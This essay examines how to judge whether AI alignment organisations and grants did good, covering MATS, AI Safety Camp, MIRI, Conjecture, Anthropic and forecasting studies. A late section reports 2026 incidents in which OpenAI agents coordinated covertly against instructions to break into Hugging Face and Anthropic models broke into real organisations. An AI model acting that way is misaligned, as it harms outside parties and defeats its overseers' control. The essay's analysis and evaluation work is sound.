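Outsiders can rarely search a company's files. If an existing memo had only a one-in-ten chance of reaching her, not seeing one multiplies the claim's odds by about 0.97, so she should stay at 48%. Anyone who treats a missing document as strong evidence against the claim has to show that outsiders would probably have seen the document if it existed.

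Even the memo would prove only that the company got the method from the organisation's paper. The company's own team might have invented the same thing three months later. To test whether the company would have adopted the method without the paper, the evaluator could check whether it had started similar work before the paper came out, and whether comparable companies that had no contact with the organisation adopted something similar at about the same time. The dispute over RLHF was mostly about how soon others would have developed it.

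The evaluator should write down a and b before she looks for the evidence. Otherwise a supporter who finds the memo will call it conclusive, and a critic will reply that companies often cite outside research to justify decisions they have already made. The critic may be right. If such memos turn up in 20% of cases where the claim is false, rather than 2%, the memo multiplies the odds by only 1.5, no more than the public praise does.

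Contribution analysis helps evaluators decide where to look for evidence. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed it around 2000 for public programmes that had no comparison group. An evaluator using it writes out the chain of events by which the programme is supposed to have its effect, and the assumptions behind each link. She collects the existing evidence, considers what else could explain the result, and writes an account of the programme's contribution. She then asks sceptics to find the weakest links, gathers more evidence on those, and revises the account.

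In the monitoring example, the engineers have to read the paper, test the method, put it into use and catch dangerous behaviour with it. If each step has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened, there is a 41% chance that all four happen. An account in which every step sounds likely can therefore be wrong.

An account can also be right but give little evidence of the net effect. In a small field where everyone reads the same papers, almost any organisation can plausibly claim to have contributed to a result. Contribution analysis doesn't show whether the result would have happened without that contribution.

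### Going back over old grants

The Long-Term Future Fund gives money to people and projects that might improve humanity's long-run prospects, many of them in AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed two rounds of the fund's grants at least two years after they were made. He searched the web and two discussion forums for each recipient, mostly without asking anyone involved, and compared what he found with what he thought the fund had hoped for.

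| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the 23 he graded, 11 (48%) met or beat expectations. If all six obscure grants had also succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Those six received more than a third of the money.

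Sempere was at first inclined to count missing information as failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that the recipients had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. Anyone who judges an organisation by a quick search may miss such work.

Sempere's grades also rest mostly on outputs. He rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, as more successful than expected because the videos' average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He added that the grant's value depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which was hard to measure. Because he graded grants against expectations, a project could do well on his scale without affecting the risk from AI.

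More recent retrospectives by funders concentrate on successes. Manifund gives selected individuals a budget to make grants with, and its *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few grants that succeed can prove the programme worthwhile, because most of the value in giving comes from rare, large successes. Its example is the $143,000 given in 2023 to Timaeus, a new research organisation that later merged with another and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

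One big enough success can outweigh a hundred failures. But the success here is another funder's decision to spend money, and Manifund would still have to show that Timaeus needed the early grant it made. One of the four people who made that grant was Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme where a founder of Timaeus had studied. That founder told MATS that it had probably brought his research programme forward by more than a year. MATS and Manifund may both deserve credit, but a judge who gives each full credit for Timaeus will count it twice.

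Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" among the funder's biggest wins. It presents MATS as an early bet that succeeded, starting with a $250,000 grant in 2019, and repeats the programme's own figure that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. The chief executive discloses that his wife joined MATS in December 2025. The letter gives useful dates and amounts but doesn't estimate how the field would have grown without the funder.

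### Training programmes and the people they reject

The results of training programmes are easier to measure than those of most alignment organisations, because the programmes can find out what jobs their participants take. In 2024 MATS surveyed participants in its first four programmes. Seventy-two (46%) replied, and 78% of those were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. Of those who had published, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

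Both figures come from people who chose to answer and had reason to feel grateful. "Possibly" is also a weak answer to count together with "probably". The 30% who would have attended without a stipend might well have been keen enough to enter the field anyway. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would otherwise have done, 24% chose independent alignment research and 13% chose alignment research with a mentor. Participants could choose more than one answer, so the two groups may overlap.

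In a later analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The written conclusions need checking against the numbers, because they rank connections and credentials above skills, but respondents mentioned improved skills most often (32 times, against 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for connections).

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into short research projects, paid outsiders to assess it. For Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin traced the publications of 101 people from three camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. After removing people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, the assessors were left with eight who had plausibly changed direction. In a separate survey, four of 24 respondents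 called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If nobody who ignored the survey had changed direction, the figure would be four out of 249.

The share of participants whom the camp turned into safety researchers could therefore be anywhere from 1.6% to 20.8%. Arb Research settled on 5–10%, giving most weight to the eight cases. That estimate is sensible, but it assumes that the camp caused the changes that followed it. The assessment discloses that Arb's directors had attended the camp, and it presents one of them as a typical example of the researchers the camp produced.

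None of these studies has a comparison group. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked the public record of 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison group either. Only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She pointed out that these programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they already have the names of those who narrowly missed a place. MATS, for example, received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers.

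She proposes comparing people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups should be alike except that one attended the programme, so a difference in their later careers is a fair estimate of its effect on people near the cut-off. The full version of this method, regression discontinuity, uses everyone's scores to estimate how far outcomes jump at the cut-off.

Suppose a programme admits 40 people and narrowly rejects another 40. Eighteen months later, 70% of those admitted and 55% of those rejected work in AI safety. The programme's estimated effect is the difference, 15 percentage points, although it could advertise the 70%. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +36 points. If ten such programmes pooled their data and found the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 22 points.

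An organiser at ML4Good, another training programme, objected that it runs its courses mostly for the best three people in a class of 15, and that comparing applicants near the cut-off leaves them out. When another commenter similarly worried that much of a class's impact might come from one person, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. She accepted that her method would be more useful to a funder for deciding whether to admit ten extra people than for deciding whether a programme should exist. The method also doesn't measure whether an AI lab would otherwise have hired somebody equally good, in which case the programme has changed who got the job without adding a researcher.

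Ryan Kidd, responding for MATS, said that its main aim was to get people into the field faster, and that results would take 6 to 18 months to arrive, which is a long time if powerful AI is only a few years away. He also worried that picking participants partly at random would waste volunteer mentors' time. That is a serious concern, but comparing past applicants requires neither random selection nor mentors' time. Such a comparison can also measure speed, by recording how long each group took to find a first job in the field. ML4Good published its own impact assessment soon after the audit and said it would try to include a comparison group next time.

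### MIRI in 2016

Funders sometimes ask experts to judge the research itself. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016 with MIRI, which was then mainly working on a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI had chosen, though not every reviewer saw every result. An Open Philanthropy employee also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research could make AI safer.

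Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, comparable to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the programme had less potential than other research it might fund. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. Part of the grant was for things the review of the papers didn't cover, such as MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

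MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If so, an unimpressed review was almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio near 1. But an organisation with weak results would also have a strong incentive to make this prediction. The funder could not find a better method, and it acknowledged that few people were clearly qualified to judge. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most favourable.

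A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was one outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2016 the result was still unpublished, so no outside academic had reviewed it. By 2017 the funder had also made more grants in the field and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

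Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance after hearing the advisers' opinions, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One favourable review can support such a modest claim, although its weight depends on how many people the funder had asked. If each of ten eminent researchers independently had a 10% chance of liking worthless work, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would like it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted another $2.65 million, though its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and in 2020 it gave a further $7.7 million. The larger grants are therefore not stronger evidence that MIRI had succeeded.

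In 2016 the advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, companies build all their most capable systems that way, so that condition looks more likely to be met than it did then. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its new research private by default, and in 2020 it said the line of research it began in 2017 had largely failed. The reviewers had read different work, so this failure doesn't prove them right.

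### Conjecture in 2023

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, got a much less friendly assessment in June 2023, about 18 months after its founding, when two anonymous critics published a long review of it. They thought its public research, taken together, fell short of a workshop paper, which is short and relatively informal. They also thought it had grown too fast, to at least 22 people, and had no clear plan for resisting its investors' wish for profit. They advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to hold back.

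The critics used Conjecture's posts, its own account of its mistakes, and conversations with people in the field. Some of their most serious charges, including that the company had misrepresented itself to funders and officials, relied on confidential sources. Conjecture called the review a "hit piece" and said it could not answer accusations whose details were hidden. It also said that most of the content came from private discussions with funders in 2022. The critics replied that over 90% came from public information and their own impressions, and they removed two details. The confidential charges deserve some weight, but outsiders cannot test them.

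The company agreed that its research output had been weak. Its stronger complaint was that the critics had mostly assessed a programme it had dropped in late 2022. But it was withholding details of its new programme because it thought publishing them might be dangerous, so the critics had little else to assess. In the later discussion, one researcher argued that a group looking for rare big discoveries should not have to produce impressive results within its first two years. Another asked how funders could tell such a group from one that would never find anything. The first researcher eventually accepted that the critics could reasonably advise people against working there, though he would have worded the advice differently.

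One part of the research turned out better than the review suggested it would. In late 2022 Conjecture's researchers had written about sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler pieces. The critics listed this work but chose three other pieces as representative. Within months of the review, Anthropic and others published larger studies using sparse autoencoders, which for a time were among the most popular tools in interpretability. Others did take up the idea, but it is much less clear that Conjecture caused this, since researchers at Anthropic had been thinking about similar ideas and the lead author of Conjecture's work had left the company before the review came out.

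Open Philanthropy had far better access to MIRI than the two critics had to Conjecture, as MIRI helped to choose the papers and read the review before publication. That cooperation also gave MIRI some influence over what the evaluators saw. Conjecture's critics were freer to be harsh, but they could check less. Both reviews are better evidence about the quality of past research than about either organisation's net effect, and a judge can use that evidence without adopting the reviews' recommendations.

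### What goes unrecorded

Both organisations kept some research private, as many alignment organisations do when they think publishing it might help people build more dangerous systems. An outside judge who can't read this research will give them too little credit if it is good, and can't criticise it if it is poor. She can ask a few trusted people to read it, though the organisation will probably choose readers it expects to be sympathetic.

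Most of the people who know enough to judge an organisation depend on the same funders as it does. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's donations to AI safety at $400 million in 2025, against $60 million for the next largest funder. An evaluator who publicly calls one of Coefficient Giving's main grants a mistake may be criticising her next source of income. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had made several detailed studies of MATS's impact but never published them. He also said he would fund an independent evaluator for the field himself if it were not an obvious conflict of interest.

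Harm is even less well documented than private research. An organisation has good reasons to record that a company adopted its safety test, but no reason to find out whether the same company used its paper to speed up a product. Evaluators' questions can have the same bias. In its review of the FLI programme, Open Philanthropy asked whether the programme had had the positive effects the funder expected, but not whether it had done harm.

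MATS asked its former participants about negative effects, and a few reported some. Its figure of 1.4% for people working on AI capabilities is one person out of 72. MATS also disclosed two more who had answered too late for the statistics, and including them makes it three out of 74, or about 4%. More than half of those surveyed had not replied, and people who had gone into capabilities work might be less inclined than others to answer a survey about alignment.

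A judge can correct for some of this by looking for harm as hard as she looks for good. She can check which papers on improving AI systems cite the organisation's work, find out where former staff went, and ask companies' product engineers, as well as their safety teams, what they took from the work.

### What to write down at the start

An evaluator's work is much easier if somebody recorded the reasons for decisions when they were made. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), for instance, gives reasons for one of the grant rounds that Sempere later graded. Such explanations let him compare the results with what the fund had hoped for.

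At the start of the window, an organisation should describe how it expects its work to lead to safer AI, including the first step that outsiders could observe. It should also record what it thinks would happen if it didn't exist, by naming the other groups working on the same problem, estimating when they would solve it, and asking staff what jobs they would otherwise take. These forecasts may be wrong, but they should be recorded early because people's memories of what they would have done will probably change once they know how things turned out.

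The evaluator needs a baseline too. If she wants to know in five years whether AI companies adopted a monitoring method because of the organisation, she should find out now which companies use anything similar and what they already plan. She should also list the evidence she would expect to see if the organisation mattered, and estimate how likely she would be to find it if the organisation did matter and if it didn't. A training programme should keep its applicants' scores and ask all applicants, including those it rejects, for permission to follow their careers. It should also decide in advance what counts as success, and have someone who doesn't know who was admitted classify the outcomes.

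The organisation can record confidential work, such as a warning to a company, by writing a dated account and publishing only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. If anyone later changed the account, the code would no longer match. The hash proves that the account existed when the hash was published, but not that it is true, so the organisation should also ask the company to confirm the warning while the people involved still work there.

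The same file should also cover harm. Staff could note every time a product team asks for help, a colleague leaves for capabilities work, or the organisation decides not to publish something. Few organisations will volunteer for this, but a donor could make it a condition of a grant and pay somebody outside the organisation to keep the file.

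## Sorting its claims by what five years can show

A complete file on an alignment organisation would show what it did and whom it influenced, but not whether it was right about AI. Many of the organisation's key claims concern systems that nobody has built yet. An evaluator can still learn something about those claims within five years if she decides in advance which observations would count for or against each one.

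She first writes each claim so that it could turn out to be false. She then asks the people who hold it what they would expect to see by the deadline if they are right, and how likely they think it is. She asks critics how likely the same observation would be if the claim is wrong. Dividing the holders' probability by the critics' gives the likelihood ratio. If both sides give the same figure, the observation shouldn't change anybody's mind, however dramatic it is.

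Questions put to experts need careful wording. CaML, a group doing research on AI alignment, asked in a poll whether safety benchmarks would become useless because models can tell when they are being tested. One commenter could not answer because they might strongly agree or strongly disagree, depending on whether the question meant 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, and today's or future ones. The commenter advised clarifying each question until a forecasting site such as Metaculus could publish it. One of the poll's organisers acknowledged the point but noted that more detail might make it harder to take part. An evaluator who is questioning a dozen experts can include that detail.

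Once she has written down the claims, she can sort them into three groups. Some can be tested now because they concern existing models or the organisation's own work. Others can be tested only on more capable systems, so by the deadline she will have indirect evidence at most. The rest concern a counterfactual, such as how AI would have developed without the organisation, which no observation can settle.

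Few disagreements about AI risk are easy to settle. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies 7,477 root disagreements about existential risk, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. About 19% are factual and 26% are forecasts, some of which will be resolved too late to help judge an organisation. The largest group, about 40%, concerns causal models, or beliefs about what causes what.

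### MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic

MIRI claims that safety methods which work on weaker AI systems will fail on superhuman ones. A weak system may behave well only because it could not get away with behaving badly. A system far more capable than its makers would have options they never tested, and if the methods failed then, there might be no second try. The claim can therefore be tested only on more capable systems, and by MIRI's reasoning the test could be fatal.

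An evaluator can still get some evidence from the years before then by checking whether a method that works on one generation of models also works on the next. If it carries over several times in a row, she should believe MIRI's claim somewhat less, although MIRI expects the failure to come later. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, gives an example from image recognition. When researchers train a classifier to resist deliberately misleading images, the images that still fool it also affect human perception. One speaker asks why gradual progress in making machines behave in human-like ways isn't also progress on aligning AGI. It may be, but MIRI worries about systems that make plans, which image classifiers don't do.

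How much the evidence can show also depends on whose view MIRI's is compared with. In an earlier argument, one alignment researcher complained that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core staff thought it impossible to align AI built with current methods. Every other researcher this person knew thought it possible, though perhaps very hard. Both views predict almost the same next five years, so the likelihood ratio between them will stay close to 1. A comparison with someone who thinks the problem is nearly solved would be more informative, because that person expects few serious failures.

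Conjecture's claim is easier to break into parts. The company's main programme since February 2023 has been cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI that reasons in ways people can understand and control. Conjecture's *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems* presents the goal as systems with predictable limits, not fully aligned AGI. Conjecture considers this goal far simpler, and a useful step towards solving alignment completely.

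It is possible now to test whether Conjecture can build a useful system of this kind. Outsiders could try to make the system do something that Conjecture had said it could not do. Testing whether the limits would hold in a much more capable system requires having such a system. If Conjecture has not built a useful system of this kind after five years, that is evidence against "far simpler", but it is not conclusive, since a small company can run out of money while pursuing a sound idea. Conjecture also needs the companies that build the most capable AI to want such systems. Cognitive emulation could work and still change nothing if those companies keep choosing models that nobody understands because those models earn more.

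Anthropic argues that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that it is better to have safety-minded companies among the leaders than to leave the lead to others. This claim is about a counterfactual, but parts of the case for it are testable, such as whether Anthropic behaves more carefully than its rivals and whether those rivals copy its safety measures.

The argument, made in reply to Ngo's posts, that Anthropic would likely support a pause in AI development is a better test, because Ngo expects the opposite. He imagined the company deciding that the world would be worse off if such an altruistic company lost ground, and so refusing to give up much for a pause. If a serious proposal for a pause comes up, people can see what Anthropic does. Ngo also said that scientific breakthroughs in alignment would make him feel significantly better about Anthropic's existence, so he has named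 something that would change his mind. But even if Anthropic gave up a lot for a pause, that would not show whether there would have been less of a race without the company.

Anthropic has explained why good behaviour by current models may reveal little about how hard alignment is. The Manifold market *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?* quotes three scenarios from the company's statement of its views on safety. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic adds that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

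Well-behaved models are therefore about equally likely in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, which call for opposite policies, so they are little help in telling the two apart. Ngo reports that a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic told him the best way to follow the company's progress was to use its model, Claude, and see how aligned it was. Claude could pass that test in either scenario. The prediction market won't settle the matter either. Its traders gave the intermediate scenario 56%, the optimistic one 11% and the pessimistic one 4%, with 29% on no clear statement before 2030. But they were betting on what Anthropic will say, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells AI models.

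The table gives one possible observation for each organisation. The probabilities are invented: a is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, and b is its probability if the claim is false.

| Claim | Observation by the deadline | a | b | Odds multiply by, if seen | Odds multiply by, if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture can build a useful system with known limits | Outside testers fail to push a working system past its stated limits | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.38 |
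| Methods that work on weaker systems will fail on superhuman ones (MIRI) | A trusted safety method stops working on a new generation of models | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 | 0.50 |
| A safety-minded company at the frontier improves the outcome (Anthropic) | Rivals adopt a costly safety measure that Anthropic adopted first | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.77 |

The test in Conjecture's row is the most informative because the claim concerns only what Conjecture can build. That claim is also the part of Conjecture's case that is furthest from showing that the company has made the world safer.

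### Why the final outcome says so little

How AI turns out is weak evidence of whether an organisation did more good than harm if the organisation only slightly changes the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that probability is 9.9% if the organisation is net good and 10.1% if it is net harmful. A judge who starts at 50% then learns that humanity has survived. The likelihood ratio is 90.1/89.9, or about 1.002, so her belief that the organisation is net good rises to 50.06%. If she instead observes a catastrophe, her belief falls to 49.5%.

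She would have to watch about 990 such worlds survive to get from 50% to 90% on survival alone, and she has only one. A five-year deadline weakens the evidence further. If only a tenth of the risk falls within those five years, survival moves her from 50% to about 50.005%.

Organisations with much bigger effects are hard to judge this way too. If the effect were fifty times as large, with a 5% chance of catastrophe in one case and 15% in the other, survival would bring her to about 53%. She would learn more from a catastrophe if investigators could trace it to something specific, such as a technique the organisation had published, but the extra evidence would come from the investigation rather than from the fact that the catastrophe had happened.

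### What concerned and sceptical forecasters expect by 2030

If the outcome provides so little evidence, the rest has to come from earlier events that the two sides expect to go differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes a search for such events. The institute brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

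Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, forecast and argued, online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard had not caused the change. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

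The participants also proposed questions about the near future, most of them due to resolve by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute rated each question by how much its answer would change people's forecasts on average. A worked example in *adversarial-collab*, the data and code behind the study, shows how a question about an important event can score zero. Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but she would still say 3% after such an attack, so the question gives her no evidence about the larger risk.

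Narrowing the gap between two people is harder than changing one person's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ann puts the risk at 20% and Bob puts it at 0.1%. Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that testers will find a certain dangerous ability in AI by 2030. She would move to 22% if they did and to 17% if they didn't. Bob thinks the chance is 20%, and he would move to 0.3% or 0.05%. If the true chance is 40%, halfway between their estimates, the gap has a 40% chance of becoming 21.7 points and a 60% chance of becoming 16.95, which averages 18.85. The gap was 19.9 points before, so learning the answer narrows it by about 5% on average. If Ann and Bob had agreed on how likely the discovery was, the gap could not have shrunk on average, because each person's possible new opinions would average out to the old one.

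One of the best real questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. This question did about as well as the invented one. The institute expected it to close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%, by 2030 for the median pair of participants. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration, while the concerned group would worry less if years went by without one.

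Apart from that, the two groups found different questions informative. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI that tries to gain power. Questions on popular subjects, such as AI's effect on the economy, were not very informative for either group. Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, so a shift of opinion in the field may not be independent evidence.

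The study was small, and the Forecasting Research Institute didn't know how far the questions overlapped, so nobody can add up the effects of several questions to see how much of the gap would close by 2030. Some of the criteria may also need work. One reader of the institute's summary could not tell how difficult an ability the criteria required, and thought the one about infiltrating secure computing clusters was much harder to meet than the others.

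Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). But they differed by centuries on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which a five-year test can do little to settle. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The groups' forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were quite close, at 40% and 30%.

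The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* checks how accurate such people are, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, all from an earlier tournament. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. A September 2025 news report, *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress*, had a headline declaring every forecaster mistaken. That is a bit harsh, as both groups did much better than educated members of the public.

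In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress. In that year's spring survey, the median expert's and median superforecaster's forecasts for the arrival of AGI were only three years apart. Faster progress than expected gives some support to people who worry about AI, since the danger they describe depends on very capable systems, but it doesn't show that such systems will have harmful goals. Equal accuracy on questions about 2025 gives no reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100, and the institute has left open how much even the 2030 results should count.

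### Predictions that somebody could grade

The AI Futures Project made its views much easier to check by attaching dates and numbers to things such as benchmark scores and company revenue. This small non-profit, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published them in April 2025 in AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and AI's abilities surge as a result. In one of its two endings, humans lose control.

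In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that most of its descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule, but the quantities it had predicted had advanced at roughly 65% of the expected pace. If that pace continued, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years.

That grade is useful, though the project gave it to itself. Other people's forecasts provide a comparison. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, checks the results of a survey from the start of 2025. The survey was meant to track something like the AI 2027 worldview. A correct forecast is stronger evidence for that view if people who reject it predicted something else. For example, a rise in benchmark scores that everybody expected would not support one view over another.

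The grade also covers only the early part of the scenario. The most important claims, that automated research will cause a surge in AI progress and that companies may then lose control, were not due in 2025. The scenario's record so far is a reason to take the project seriously on the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about misaligned AI, and it doesn't show whether publishing the scenario did more good than harm.

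Some sceptics have made predictions that are just as easy to check. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* states its main prediction in its title. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues that a collapse of the AI bubble would be a strong sign that optimism about AI had been misplaced. Its author fears that people would explain the collapse away, and cites the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has often found ways to call his failed predictions "essentially correct". Since about 2018, Elon Musk has similarly kept postponing his forecast date for fully self-driving Teslas by another year.

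A test like this can be informative if it gives one result but not if it gives the other. One sceptic pointed out that if computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence that AGI is not close, but their being able to is not strong evidence that AGI is close. IBM's Deep Blue could play competently in 1996. By the same argument, a crash in AI investment would be stronger evidence against imminent AGI than a boom is for it. A crash might also have other causes, such as high interest rates, so forecasters should decide in advance how much one would change their forecasts.

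### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

In a 2025 essay, the founders of Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI, complained that nothing AI models do could count against the argument made by MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On their account, MIRI can treat misbehaviour as confirmation of the danger and can explain good behaviour by saying that the models may be too weak to misbehave or clever enough to wait. Anthropic's warning that the worst scenario may look like the best one is open to the same objection.

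The usual reply is that some true claims can't be tested early. If an engineer says that a bridge will collapse under a 60-tonne lorry, ten years of cars crossing it safely don't refute her. She can defend her claim with calculations and tests on the steel. Nor can anyone confirm the opposite claim about AI, that current methods will keep working, until superhuman systems exist. Rejecting claims because they can't be tested today would mean rejecting both.

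That reply protects the claim but not every argument for it. Suppose MIRI's supporters think serious misbehaviour by current models has a probability of 90% if MIRI is right and 60% if it is wrong. Seeing misbehaviour then multiplies the odds that MIRI is right by 1.5, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.25. Supporters who count misbehaviour as evidence for MIRI must therefore count its absence as evidence against. They could instead say that misbehaviour is equally likely either way, but then neither good nor bad behaviour is evidence about whether MIRI is right.

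The concerned forecasters in the 2023 study passed this test, because they said in advance that they would worry less if METR and similar groups found nothing. They did put more weight than the sceptics on theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this followed from their position, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic only has to point out that it has never happened.

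Another commenter accepted this explanation but thought it did not help the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, the commenter wrote, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. People who work on AI safety also have a motive to believe it, since it would make them some of the most important people in history. Those are good reasons for doubt, but forecasters with similar records have also underestimated AI progress, so their disbelief is weaker evidence than the commenter thought.

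### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

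Ngo took these events as evidence that current safety work is failing. A commenter on his first post said technical AI safety had become surprisingly good. Ngo called this bizarre after all the hacking incidents, and said even people at the AI companies had stopped saying it. The commenter replied that the incidents did show a problem with current AI systems, and probably with the culture in parts of the companies, but that some lines of safety research were still fruitful.

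Under his second post, another reader was more favourable, arguing that current systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, chiefly because they refrain and partly because of safeguards. If so, training has already achieved something. Someone else wrote that incidents like the one at Hugging Face were bound to happen and that they give researchers and politicians concrete examples. But AI companies have good commercial reasons to fix obvious problems, which suggests the incidents will do little about any that are harder to see.

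People also disagree about what the agents were doing. CaML's poll asked whether most evidence of misalignment comes from models role-playing (acting out a character suggested by the setup) or misunderstanding the task, rather than pursuing goals that would persist in other situations. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. That could be a misunderstood task or an unwanted goal. One respondent to the poll called the question meaningless, arguing that a language model only ever plays roles, and compared it to saying that most evidence of crime is really people playing the part of a criminal.

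Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether or not the agents' goals would persist, but their persistence matters a lot for predicting how stronger systems would behave. Researchers could test it now by putting the same models in settings that have nothing to do with hacking or scores and seeing whether they still exceed their instructions.

The incidents count heavily against the claim that current training reliably keeps agents within their limits. They support MIRI's claim less than they seem to, because MIRI predicts that methods which work on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones, whereas these methods failed on existing systems. Someone who thinks alignment is difficult but solvable could have expected the same failures. The incidents count mildly against Anthropic, whose case depends on being more careful than its rivals. An evaluator would want to know how often each company's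 agents broke out, how soon the company noticed, and whether it told anyone.

It is also unclear whether the July break-in would count towards the forecasters' question about METR. Coordinating an attack in violation of instructions is alarming, but it differs from copying oneself or avoiding shutdown. Both sides would do better to settle this before 2030.

### Whether a correct prediction vindicates a strategy

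Years before ChatGPT, Christiano argued that people might build AGI by scaling up existing methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this prosaic AGI and proposed doing alignment research on systems built with those methods. The commenter who praised recent safety work wrote under Ngo's post that events had resoundingly vindicated the worldview of Christiano and Dario Amodei, and that their predictions had been better than anyone else's.

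Ngo agreed about the prediction. He wrote that AI is now much closer to AGI and that nobody has learned anything fundamentally new about intelligence along the way. But prosaic AGI was also a research strategy, and he thought the prediction and the strategy were less closely related than they seem. The strategy also depends on the claim that practical work on current systems will produce safety methods good enough for much more capable ones.

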